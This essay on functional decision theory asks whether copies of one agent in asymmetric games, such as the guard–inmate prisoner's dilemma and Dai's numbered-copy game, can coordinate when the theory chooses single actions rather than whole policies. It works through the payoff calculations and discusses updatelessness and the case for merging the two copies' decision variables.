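# Whether functional decision theory can handle asymmetric dilemmas when it recommends one action at a time

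## What functional decision theory says and what makes a dilemma asymmetric

Functional decision theory (FDT) holds that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its own decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed it as a rival to the two established accounts, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). FDT's simplest success is in a prisoner's dilemma between identical copies of one agent. Each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Two FDT copies cooperate, while two CDT copies betray each other.

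The problem arises when the copies differ slightly, for instance when one learns that it plays a guard and the other learns that it plays an inmate. Whether this difference should matter depends on the exact formula, and mostly on where the observation $x$ appears in it.

### Three ways to evaluate an action

All three theories rank actions by expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A bet that pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of 3, so it beats a certain 2. Yudkowsky and Soares write the general form as

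$$\mathcal{EU}(a) = \sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\cdot \mathcal{U}(o_j).$$

Here $a$ is an action, the $o_j$ are the possible outcomes, $\mathcal{U}(o_j)$ is the value the agent puts on an outcome, and $x$ is what the agent has observed. $P(a \hookrightarrow o_j; x)$ is the probability that $o_j$ occurs in a hypothetical scenario where the agent does $a$ after observing $x$. The theories disagree about how to construct that scenario.

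It is easy to make mistakes when imagining what would happen if an agent acted differently. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a student notices that not studying is more fun whether she passes or fails her exam, and concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to hold the exam result fixed, although it depends on whether she studies. Nobody defends her reasoning, but there is still disagreement about what else should vary when an agent imagines a different action.

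EDT varies everything that correlates with the action, so the agent in effect asks which action would be the best news. CDT varies only what the action causes. FDT varies whatever depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure; in the words of MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), from the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, the agent looks for the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". The formulas are:

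| Theory | Action it prescribes after observation $x$ |
|---|---|
| EDT | $\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{OBS}=x,\ \mathrm{ACT}=a)$ |
| CDT | $\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\mathrm{ACT}=a),\ \mathrm{OBS}=x)$ |
| FDT | $\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a))$ |

$V$ is the value of the outcome, and $\mathbb{E}$ is its expectation under $P$, the agent's prior (its probabilities before the observation). OBS and ACT are the variables for what the agent sees and does. "Argmax" picks the action with the highest score. $G$ is a graph whose arrows record only causal dependence for CDT, and both causal and logical dependence for FDT. The underlined expression $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})$ names the variable in the agent's model that stands for FDT's output on those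 three inputs.

The operator $do(\ldots)$ comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and denotes an intervention. The agent sets a variable to a chosen value, cuts the arrows that lead into it, and then follows the arrows that lead out, recomputing each variable it reaches. Every other variable keeps its old probability.

FDT differs from CDT in two ways. First, an FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision procedure, whereas a CDT agent intervenes on its physical act. Second, a CDT agent conditions on an observation, but an FDT agent uses it only to select the variable on which to intervene. The whole problem of asymmetric dilemmas comes from this second difference.

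Two standard cases show that FDT differs from both EDT and CDT. In Newcomb's problem, an open box holds \$1,000. A closed box holds \$1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An FDT agent values taking only the closed box at \$990,000 and taking both at \$11,000, so it takes only the closed box. An EDT agent does the same, while a CDT agent takes both because the contents are already settled. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. The CDT and FDT agents both smoke.

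### What the copies share

The predictor and the lesion both correlate with the agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish them by subjunctive dependence, which holds between two things when both depend on the output of the same computation, whether or not they are causally linked. They give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Neither influences the other, but anyone who reads 7336 on one can infer what the other shows, and anyone who imagines a different sum on one has to imagine it on both. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colors are merely correlated, since making one green would leave the other pink. A good predictor is related to the agent as one calculator's sum is to the other's, but the lesion is not, because it does not compute anything about the agent's choice.

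A well-known problem with this notion is that it requires imagining that a fixed function returns something other than what it does return. That is logically impossible, and no accepted theory settles what else would then be true. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out such dependencies from evidence perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and for now they require the graph $G$ as an input. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likewise points out that a full calculation would need a rule for the probabilities of outcomes on the supposition that FDT recommended a given act. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls these logical counterfactuals FDT's "most problematic element" and tries to recover the theory's central intuitions through a form of evidential reasoning instead. In practice, whoever models a problem chooses the arrows in the graph, and FDT's verdict is only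 as good as those choices. There is little room to dispute them when the problem involves exact copies with the same input.

Take a program, copy it, and put the copies in separate rooms with the same information and no way to communicate. They play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* uses (own payoff first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
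|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose a CDT copy thinks the other will cooperate with probability $p$. The intervention $do(\mathrm{ACT}=\textit{cooperate})$ cuts the arrow from the shared program to the copy's own act, so $p$ doesn't change. Cooperating is worth $2p$, and defecting is worth $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever $p$ is, so both copies defect and each gets 1. Causal theorists accept this result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperation "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is good evidence that the other player cooperates but doesn't cause it.

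An FDT copy intervenes one step further up the graph, on the variable $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G})$, which has an arrow to each copy's act. The variable has no $x$ because nobody has observed anything. Setting it to "cooperate" makes both copies cooperate, for a payoff of 2, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1, so the copy cooperates. It does not compare the outcomes worth 3 and 0, because they would require one deterministic function to return two answers on the same input. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, summarize the method as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

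(EDT also gives 2 against 1 here, by treating the copy's own cooperation as evidence about its twin. The twin case alone cannot tell EDT and FDT apart, which is why the lesion was needed.)

FDT can recommend cooperation even when the link between the players' decisions is imperfect. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers players whose decisions are only 80% correlated, so that setting one's own output to "cooperate" makes the other cooperate with probability 0.8. With the payoffs above, and the same 80% link for defection, cooperating is worth $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$ and defecting is worth $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 3 = 1.4$. The break-even point is a 75% link. Against a CDT agent, which does not share the decision function, the FDT agent defects, as other agents do. FDT therefore has no general preference for cooperation. It recommends cooperating here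 only when the graph has an arrow linking the two players' decisions and the link is strong enough.

### How the symmetry can fail

The twin argument used two premises: the copies run the same function, and they run it on the same input. An asymmetric dilemma is a game in which copies of one agent, or similar agents, know they have different roles. A role is a position in the game that fixes a player's payoffs or instructions, and the player learns its role by observation. Symmetry can fail in several different ways, which discussions of the topic tend to conflate.

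The mildest failure of symmetry is a difference in what the copies observe. Suppose one copy finds a red card on the table and the other finds a green one, with the payoffs exactly as before. The colours carry no information about the game, but the copy with the red card now intervenes on $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\textit{red})$ and the other on $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\textit{green})$. These are two different variables. A function must give the same output each time it receives the same input, but it can give different outputs for different inputs.

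Payoffs can differ too. Ordinary game theory treats this as a separate topic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives it its own section right after the symmetric game. Unequal payoffs affect FDT less directly, through what the players know. If a lottery awards one of the two copies an extra 1 in every cell of the table, and neither copy learns who won, both still run on the same input. Averaged over the lottery, cooperation is worth 2.5 and defection 1.5, so the twin argument still holds. Once the copies learn the result, the difference in payoffs enters the formula through $x$, just as the coloured cards did. The guard–inmate dilemma, in which the guard's payoffs are a little better throughout, has this structure. A flat bonus doesn't change how each player ranks the outcomes, but less even differences can make the two players disagree about which joint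 plan is best, which adds a conflict of interest to the coordination problem.

Finally, the players may have different goals or different programs. Somebody may have edited one copy to want something else, or the opponent may never have been a copy. *Functional Decision Theory* gives a small example of different goals in its treatment of the smoking lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the lesion determines which of two utility functions the agent has, one that values smoking and one that slightly dislikes it. Their graph has a separate variable for FDT run with each utility function, and when the agent intervenes on the first, the second keeps its earlier probability. So in the published theory, a change of goals moves the agent to a different variable, as a change of observation does. But players with different programs also need a reason to think that their programs are similar in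 the relevant respect, and Soares and Levinstein say that no full theory of such similarity exists.

The coloured-card case is the most useful of these for testing the formula. The copies share a program and a way of valuing outcomes, so neither hostility nor a difference in how they reason could explain a failure to coordinate.

### An action or a policy

The agent could choose what to do for each card before one comes up, rather than choosing an action afterward. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every observation the agent might receive. With two possible observations and two actions, there are four policies.

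A one-player case shows how the two ways of choosing relate. In the transparent Newcomb problem both boxes are open to view, and the predictor, again 99% reliable, fills the large box if she predicts that the agent will take only that box *on seeing it full*. The agent therefore might observe "full" or "empty". Scored before any observation, the policies come out as follows:

| If full | If empty | Expected value |
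|---|---|---|
| take one | take both | \$990,010 |
| take one | take one | \$990,000 |
| take both | take both | \$11,000 |
| take both | take one | \$10,010 |

An agent that chooses policies picks the top row. FDT's published formula instead takes an observation and selects the single action whose selection *for that observation* has the highest expected value. Suppose the agent sees a full box, and let $q$ be the probability that she would have taken both boxes had the large one been empty. Setting the output for "full" to "take one" is worth $990{,}000 + 10q$ dollars, and setting it to "take both" is worth $10{,}010 + 990q$. The first is larger for every possible $q$, so she can choose her action for "full" without knowing what she would have done on "empty". Had she seen an empty box, the same procedure would have selected taking both, which is worth \$990,010 against \$990,000 for taking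 one, so the two separate choices together form the best policy.

Her calculation gives weight to a world in which the box is empty even though she is looking at a full one. Her choice is therefore updateless, meaning that she evaluates it from the standpoint she held before the observation. Yudkowsky and Soares print "OBS = *full*" next to the intervention when they work through this problem. Taken literally, that would delete the empty-box world, but their arithmetic keeps it. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, an online essay that argues for the objection about roles, notes a similar ambiguity in the general definition and charitably reads FDT as updateless. That reading seems right, since the official formula does not condition on $x$.

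Being updateless and choosing a policy are separate properties, though they are easily confused. An agent following the one-action rule evaluates its options from the earlier standpoint, but those options are only single actions. Updateless decision theory, Wei Dai's forerunner of FDT, exists in both forms. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) describes an original version that scores possible outputs for the input received and a successor, UDT1.1, that scores whole input-output mappings.

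Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred formalisation chooses among policies rather than single actions, and that this matters in "certain multi-agent dilemmas" but not in the problems they discuss. In the transparent Newcomb problem, for example, the best response to a full box does not depend on the plan for an empty one. Such independence is not guaranteed when the two observations belong to two players who act at the same time. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses a relevant principle for a single agent's sequence of acts, that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out at each step. Copies in different roles raise the same issue, except that different copies carry out the steps.

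FDT sets one output for one observation, so it is unclear whether it can still coordinate copies of an agent that observe different things. The copy with the red card can set what FDT returns on "red". It would like the copy with the green card to cooperate as well, but the output on "green" is a different variable, and the formula offers no way to set both. The graph may contain another link between the two outputs that lets the copies coordinate. Without one, they may defect against each other. If they do, the natural repair is to let the agent choose a whole policy, but the repaired theory may no longer be functional decision theory.

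## Applying the one-action rule to two copies with different roles

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* turns the worry about separate outputs into a definite game, the guard–inmate dilemma. Someone clones a deterministic agent, makes one copy a guard and the other an inmate at random, and tells each copy its own role. The copies cannot communicate. They then play a prisoner's dilemma in which the guard gets 1 more than the inmate would get in the same position (inmate's payoff first):

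| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Inmate cooperates** | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| **Inmate defects** | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

In either role, a player gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 4 if the other defects, yet each player is 4 better off if both cooperate than if both defect. Copies that never learned their roles would cooperate, as in the lottery example. Each would then expect a payoff of 3.5, averaged over the two roles, compared with −0.5 if both defected.

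### Running the rule

Once the copies learn their roles, the graph needs two FDT variables, as it did for the coloured cards. One is for the observation $g$, "I am the guard", and the other is for the observation $i$, "I am the inmate". The variable $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{g})$ has an arrow to the guard's act, and $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{i})$ has an arrow to the inmate's act. Both acts have arrows to the outcome. No arrow connects the two FDT variables.

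The guard intervenes on $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{g})$ by setting it to "cooperate", following the arrows out, and recomputing the guard's act and the outcome. Those arrows don't lead to $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{i})$, so the inmate's recommendation keeps the same probability. Let $r$ be the probability that the inmate cooperates. Under the guard's payoffs, cooperating is worth $4r - 4(1-r) = 8r - 4$. Setting the variable to "defect" also leaves $r$ unchanged, and defecting is worth $6r$. Defecting is better by $4 - 2r$, which is always at least 2, so the guard defects.

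The inmate does the same calculation with the other variable. If the guard cooperates with probability $s$, cooperating is worth $3s - 5(1-s) = 8s - 5$ to the inmate and defecting is worth $5s - (1-s) = 6s - 1$. Defecting is again better by $4 - 2s$. Both copies therefore defect and get 0 and −1, when they could have had 4 and 3.

This is the post's objection worked out with numbers. The copies follow FDT's formula exactly, yet they reach the same outcome as CDT twins.

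### Whether the guard should count the inmate's position

The calculation above uses only the guard's payoffs, so the guard has taken its role as given. An updateless FDT would not allow that. The published definition leaves some doubt about whether FDT is updateless, because its general formula for expected utility takes $x$ as an input. The post grants the updateless reading because an updating FDT would face much worse problems. An agent who conditioned on the full box in the transparent Newcomb problem would compare \$1,001,000 for taking both boxes with \$1,000,000 for taking one. She would take both, and FDT would lose one of its main advantages.

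There is also good evidence that FDT's inventors meant it to be updateless. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a blackmailer who starts a program that will publish a damaging secret, costing the victim \$1,000,000, unless the victim pays \$1,000. The blackmailer starts the program only if she predicts that the victim would pay, and she wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009. A victim who updates on receiving the blackmail letter will pay, since \$1,000 is less than \$1,000,000. The FDT agent refuses because, before the letter arrives, the expected cost of refusing is $0.0009 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900$ dollars, while the expected cost of paying is \$1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she should refuse even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer made a mistake.

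The theory's history also supports this conclusion. According to *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, FDT and updateless decision theory superseded Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory because it fails on dilemmas like counterfactual mugging. In that dilemma, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives a larger sum to an agent it expects would have paid on tails. Only an agent who still gives weight to heads after seeing tails has a reason to pay.

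The updateless reading is probably correct, not just charitable, but then the payoff calculation has to reflect it, and the post skips this step. It argues that the guard's intervention doesn't change the inmate's act and that FDT "therefore recommends defection". That follows if the guard compares only the guard's payoffs. An updateless copy also has to count the possibility that it would be the inmate, just as the agent facing a full box counts the possibility of an empty one.

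Before the assignment, each copy had an even chance of either role. Suppose that a copy has learned it is the guard and is considering what FDT should return on $g$. In half of the cases it counts, it is the guard and gets $8r-4$ from cooperating or $6r$ from defecting. In the other half it is the inmate, and its twin is the guard, whose act depends on the very variable that the copy is now setting. If that variable says "cooperate", the copy as inmate gets $3r + 5(1-r) = 5 - 2r$. If it says "defect", the copy gets $-5r - (1-r) = -4r - 1$. Averaging the two halves gives

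$$\text{cooperate on } g:\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(8r-4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5-2r) = 3r + 0.5,$$

$$\text{defect on } g:\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(6r) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-4r-1) = r - 0.5.$$

Cooperating is better by $2r + 1$, whatever the value of $r$. The inmate's calculation also favors cooperating. So on the reading that the post grants, FDT recommends cooperation in the post's own game, even though the two variables never change together. A guard gains between 2 and 4 by defecting, but the inmate loses between 6 and 8, and an updateless copy cares about both because it might have been the inmate.

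This rescue depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for being the only cooperator drops from −5 to −8 for the inmate and from −4 to −7 for the guard, and the rest of the table stays the same, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma with a bonus of 1 for the guard. The two payoffs now add up to 7 when both cooperate and to −2 when only one does. Before the roles are assigned, cooperating on $g$ is therefore worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(7r - 2(1-r)) = 4.5r - 1$, and defecting is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(-2r - (1-r)) = -0.5r - 0.5$. Cooperating is worth more only if $r$ is above 0.1.

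| The guard's calculation | Cooperating | Defecting | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role taken as given, original payoffs | $8r - 4$ | $6r$ | defect |
| Updateless, original payoffs | $3r + 0.5$ | $r - 0.5$ | cooperate |
| Updateless, harsher payoffs | $4.5r - 1$ | $-0.5r - 0.5$ | cooperate only if $r > 0.1$ |

With the harsher payoffs, the one-action rule needs a value for $r$, and the published theory doesn't supply one. Yudkowsky and Soares could leave the corresponding probability open in the transparent Newcomb problem because the answer was the same for every value. Here the guard would have to work out what FDT returns on $i$, which depends on how likely the inmate thinks it is that the guard will cooperate, and that is what the guard is trying to decide. If both copies expect cooperation, both cooperate, and if both expect defection, both defect. Their expectations are correct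 in either case, so by the formula, the copies that defect have made no mistake, even though each gets 4 less than it would if both cooperated.

(Defection also comes back with the original payoffs if the prior $P$ already contains the role, say because each copy came into existence with its role in memory. The formula then has no earlier standpoint to return to, and comparing $8r-4$ with $6r$ is the right calculation even for an updateless agent. The post doesn't describe the game this way, since its copies receive their roles after the cloning.)

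The objection therefore holds, but in a narrower form than the post states. Because the two variables are separate, neither copy can choose the other's recommendation. In some games that is enough to leave them with a bad outcome, though the separation alone does not make FDT copies defect.

### A common source for both recommendations

A defender of FDT might reply that the graph is wrong because the guard and the inmate are running the same program, with the same way of weighing reasons. Both recommendations, the defender would say, come from some shared computation $C$, and the graph should take that into account.

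The post anticipates this and replies that $C$ doesn't help. When the guard sets $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{g})$, the intervention cuts the arrow from $C$, so it doesn't change $C$ and can't affect the inmate through it.

For example, in the game with the harsher payoffs, suppose that $C$ is a general disposition that is cooperative with probability 0.05, and that each recommendation matches $C$ with probability 0.95, independently of the other. The inmate then cooperates with probability $r = 0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.095$. A guard who intervenes keeps $r$ at 0.095 for both options. The guard therefore values cooperating at about −0.57 and defecting at about −0.55, and so defects.

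If the guard instead conditioned on its own recommendation, learning that FDT returns "cooperate" on $g$ would raise the probability that $C$ is cooperative from 0.05 to 0.5, which would raise the inmate's probability of cooperating to 0.5. Learning that FDT returns "defect" would lower the inmate's probability of cooperating to about 0.05. Cooperating would be worth 1.25 and defecting about −0.53, so the guard would cooperate, and by the same reasoning so would the inmate. The two calculations use the same graph and probabilities, and differ only in whether the guard's recommendation counts as evidence about $C$.

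The reply is correct about Pearl's operator. How much it counts against FDT depends on whether this graph is the right one and whether Pearl's operator is essential to the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares are not strongly committed to either. They first write FDT with an operator called "true", which takes a logical sentence and gives the agent's probabilities supposing the sentence is true. They don't know how to define it, so they fall back on Pearl's $do$ and a ready-made graph. They also mention that some functional decision theorists hope for a version that conditions on logical facts, which would be the second calculation above, but nobody has formally defined conditioning on a false logical sentence. Someone who thinks that "FDT cooperates as guard" should have implications for the inmate can fairly say that the graph with $C$ on top fails to encode them.

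The post says the graph can't have an arrow running directly from one recommendation to the other, because a function can recommend different actions to guards and inmates without contradiction. This shows that the two outputs needn't match, but they could still be dependent. A 99% reliable predictor can also be wrong without contradiction, and Yudkowsky and Soares still draw an arrow from the agent's decision to the prediction. A better reason for doubt is that Pearl's graphs don't allow loops. With an arrow from the guard's recommendation to the inmate's, intervening on the guard's would affect the inmate's, but intervening on the inmate's would cut the arrow and leave the guard's unchanged. Since both copies use the same $G$, the arrow can help only one of them.

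The remaining option is to merge the two variables, on the view that being called "guard" and getting an extra 1 is irrelevant to the decision. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to reason this way about an agent who wants to get fit but dislikes every visit to the gym. If there are "no relevant differences" between this week's decision and next week's, they say, she should assume that skipping today means skipping later too. Taken literally, the formula doesn't support that assumption, because her observations differ from week to week and so does the variable. In the transparent Newcomb problem, however, they use separate variables for seeing a full box and seeing an empty one. Those two observations obviously call for different treatment, and perhaps the roles of guard and inmate don't, but the theory has no rule for telling which differences are relevant.

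*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay on FDT's impossible suppositions, points out that FDT "doesn't really specify what depends on what when a change is made". One way to imagine that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336 is to suppose that addition goes wrong for that pair of numbers only, so 1 + 6288 + 1047 is still 7336. Another is to suppose that the plus sign stands for some other operation, so many other sums change as well. The guard faces the same choice when it imagines FDT returning "cooperate" on $g$. The inmate's recommendation stays the same if FDT differs only at that input, but it probably changes too if FDT is a more cooperative procedure in general.

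The post's graph amounts to the one-input supposition. This is the more natural reading of the published formula, which has a variable for one particular input and does not specify what happens at neighbouring ones, though it is not the only reading that fits the idea behind the theory. A defender who prefers the other supposition has to say how far the change spreads, and should not choose a graph just because it makes the copies cooperate.

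### Whether an agent would choose the rule in advance

The post's title refers to a test that Yudkowsky and Soares set themselves. They expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use, and they fault CDT for failing to. A CDT agent who knows that a Newcomb predictor will examine her tomorrow would rewrite herself today to take one box if she could. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this and hold that it can be rational to have a plan one will later have reason to abandon. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that answer and claim that FDT agents "always act as they would have precommitted to act" and that FDT is, as far as they know, "reflectively stable in fair problems".

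In the test for the guard–inmate dilemma, an agent learns today that someone will clone her tomorrow and put the copies through the game. She can keep her present decision rule or install another, and both copies will inherit whatever she picks. If the rule leads both copies to defect, each copy's expected payoff is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = -0.5$. If she installs "cooperate in this game, whatever your role", it is 3.5. Today's choice physically causes what both copies do, so the argument doesn't depend on reasoning about logical dependence. Under CDT, EDT and FDT, she should install the cooperative rule if the alternative is mutual defection.

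An FDT that treats the role as given fails the test outright, because the agent would use FDT today to decide not to be an FDT agent tomorrow. With the original payoffs, updateless FDT passes, because her copies cooperate anyway and she gains nothing from a replacement. With the harsher payoffs, the result depends on what she thinks her copies will expect of each other. If she can't be sure that they will put $r$ above 0.1, the replacement is worth having, and she would give up as much as 4 in payoff for it if she thought they were certain to defect.

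It is hard to dismiss the game as unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that dilemma. Nobody in the guard–inmate dilemma inspects the agent's theory and punishes her for it. Every agent meets her own copy, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma that Yudkowsky and Soares use to recommend FDT. The copies that defect under the harsher payoffs also have accurate beliefs, since each correctly expects the other to defect. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies. A reader called Menotim made this point in response to the post, which now has a note limiting its criticism to the formula as published.

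If FDT failed the test, it would also lose another of its claimed advantages. Yudkowsky and Soares criticise EDT because its followers would sometimes pay to remain ignorant. For example, an EDT agent in the transparent Newcomb problem would rather wear a blindfold than see the boxes. FDT agents supposedly never pay to avoid information. But two copies who don't know their roles share a single variable and cooperate, for an expected 3.5 each. If telling them their roles leads them both to defect, each would have paid up to 4 not to be told.

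## Testing whether linking the two roles' choices is enough

A defender of single actions can still try to link the two roles' choices. If the guard can assume that the inmate will do whatever the guard does, one action settles the outcome for both, and neither copy needs a full plan. But FDT has no rule for telling which differences between copies are irrelevant enough to allow this assumption. A fairly good test is whether swapping the roles' names turns one copy's reasoning into the other's. The guard–inmate dilemma passes this test, but so does a game in which linking the choices guarantees that both copies lose.

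### Swapping the names of the roles

Two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and the other in a blue room, and each knows both colours. The copy in the red room considers the trace of its own run, a step-by-step record of the computation, and supposes that it ends in "cooperate". The copy can't write out the whole trace, because the trace would have to contain itself, but it can still reason about it. If it swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the trace, each step still follows from the one before, as long as no rule in the program treats the colours differently. The edited trace is therefore a correct record of what the program does in the blue room, and it also ends in "cooperate". So if one copy cooperates, the other does too, and the same goes for defecting. The copy only has to compare mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and it cooperates.

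The copies don't need the same source text. One could be written in C and the other in an invented dialect of C with upper and lower case swapped. Translating between the two never changes what a program does, so the copy can add a translation step to its proof and reach the same conclusion.

The guard–inmate dilemma needs a different extra step because the guard's payoffs are all 1 higher than the inmate's. Given the same expectation about the other copy, the inmate values each action at exactly 1 less than the guard does, so comparisons between actions come out the same. Swapping the role names and shifting the numbers therefore turns a trace of the guard's reasoning into a trace of the inmate's. After the swap, the updateless calculation still favors cooperating, by $2s+1$ on $i$ instead of $2r+1$ on $g$.

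A modeller who accepts this argument can replace the two FDT variables with a single one that has arrows to both copies' acts. This restores the usual case for cooperation between twins, which *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* summarises. The only remaining outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so each copy cooperates even if it takes its role as given. The guard no longer needs a separate estimate of what the inmate will do. The harsher payoffs make no difference either, because they apply only when one copy cooperates and the other defects, which the shared variable rules out.

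The relabelling argument establishes something about the program's behaviour, and a decision theory still has to say what to do with it. Two CDT copies also have traces that turn into each other, but they still defect. An FDT copy gives the match weight, provided the graph contains the link. (The copy finds the link by supposing that its program cooperates and deducing what else must be true. That is closer to conditioning on a logical fact than to cutting arrows, so in Pearl's framework someone has to do this reasoning before drawing the graph.)

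The argument fails if the program contains a rule such as "never trust a guard", or if the prior makes guards more likely to defect than inmates. It can also fail because of the payoffs. If the guard's payoffs are doubled from 4, 6, −4 and 0 to 8, 12, −8 and 0, the guard still ranks the outcomes as before, but an updateless copy also counts what its action does to the other role, and the guard's gains and losses now weigh twice as much. Cooperating on $g$ is better by $3r-1$, which is negative when $r$ is below a third, whereas cooperating on $i$ is better by $4+3s$, which is always positive. Swapping names no longer turns one calculation into the other, so the modeller can't justify a shared variable by appealing to symmetry. The copies can still reach cooperation, because the guard can work out that the inmate will cooperate regardless and so set $r$ to 1.

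The shared variable seems defensible in the original dilemma. FDT's formula has no term for being a guard or an inmate, and a constant bonus gives a copy no reason to reach different recommendations in the two roles. If every asymmetric dilemma were like this one, adding the link might be enough.

### Copies that have to choose differently

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* compares the guard–inmate problem to one that Dai found in UDT1, his original version of updateless decision theory. Dai's example is simpler because the players want exactly the same thing. A trustworthy being, Omega, tells an agent that it has just copied her and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets \$10 if they choose different options and nothing otherwise.

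| | Copy 2 chooses A | Copy 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 chooses A** | \$0, \$0 | \$10, \$10 |
| **Copy 1 chooses B** | \$10, \$10 | \$0, \$0 |

Let $S(1)$ be what the program returns on the input "1", and $S(2)$ what it returns on "2". Copy 1 wants to know what $S(1)=A$ would imply about $S(2)$. Dai considers two possible answers and finds that neither helps.

Suppose first that the outputs match, so that $S(1)=A$ implies $S(2)=A$ and, by symmetry, $S(1)=B$ implies $S(2)=B$. Each copy then expects \$0 whether it chooses A or B, and both get \$0.

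Now suppose that the outputs are opposite, so that $S(1)=A$ implies $S(2)=B$ and $S(1)=B$ implies $S(2)=A$. Copy 1 expects \$10 from either option, so it might break the tie alphabetically and take A. But copy 2 also expects \$10 from either option and breaks the tie the same way, so both take A and get \$0.

The copies lose whether they assume that they will match or that they will differ. The first assumption is correct but doesn't help them, and the second is false because their tie-breaking rule ignores their numbers. A tie-breaking rule that used the numbers, such as "take A if you are 1 and B if you are 2", would make the second assumption true. But that rule is already a complete plan for both inputs, and comparing A with B didn't produce it.

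The relabelling test shows where the two assumptions come from. The number game stays the same if 1 and 2 trade places, so a program that treats the numbers alike must return the same option on both. The game also stays the same if 1 and 2 trade places and A and B do too, so a program unaffected by this double swap must return opposite options. No deterministic program can satisfy both conditions. "Take A when there is a tie" treats the numbers alike but not the letters, so the first condition applies and the copies match. This conflict can't arise in the guard–inmate dilemma, because swapping "cooperate" with "defect" would change the payoffs.

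This is a problem for the proposed repair. The number game passes the test that justified a shared variable for the guard and the inmate, and it does so more cleanly, since there is no bonus to subtract. But if a single variable gives both copies the same option, there are only two possible outcomes, both worth \$0, so the copies can't win whatever their beliefs or the payoff for success. With separate variables, they have a chance of winning. If copy 1 thinks that copy 2 will choose B with probability $t$, then A is worth $10t$ dollars and B is worth $10(1-t)$. Copy 1 will choose A if $t$ is above one half, and the copies will win if copy 2 does choose B.

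The difference in inputs was an obstacle in the guard–inmate dilemma, but here it is the only thing that can let the copies choose differently. Without the numbers from Omega, two deterministic copies in identical surroundings would have to make the same choice. A modeller who merges the variables discards this difference.

Making the rule updateless doesn't help either. Both positions get the same payoff in every outcome, so averaging over the two numbers a copy could have received changes nothing. The number game is therefore a cleaner counterexample than the guard–inmate dilemma with its original payoffs, where updatelessness alone was enough for cooperation.

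How well two copies do can depend on what the modeller calls their options. Suppose instead that each copy gets \$10 if they choose the *same* option. Two copies who assume that they will match now win, even with an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. But this is the number game with the names of copy 2's options swapped. Ordinary game theory ignores this renaming because it doesn't change the possible outcomes or payoffs. An agent that reasons from "my copy will do the same as I do" can't ignore it, because "the same" means the option with the same name.

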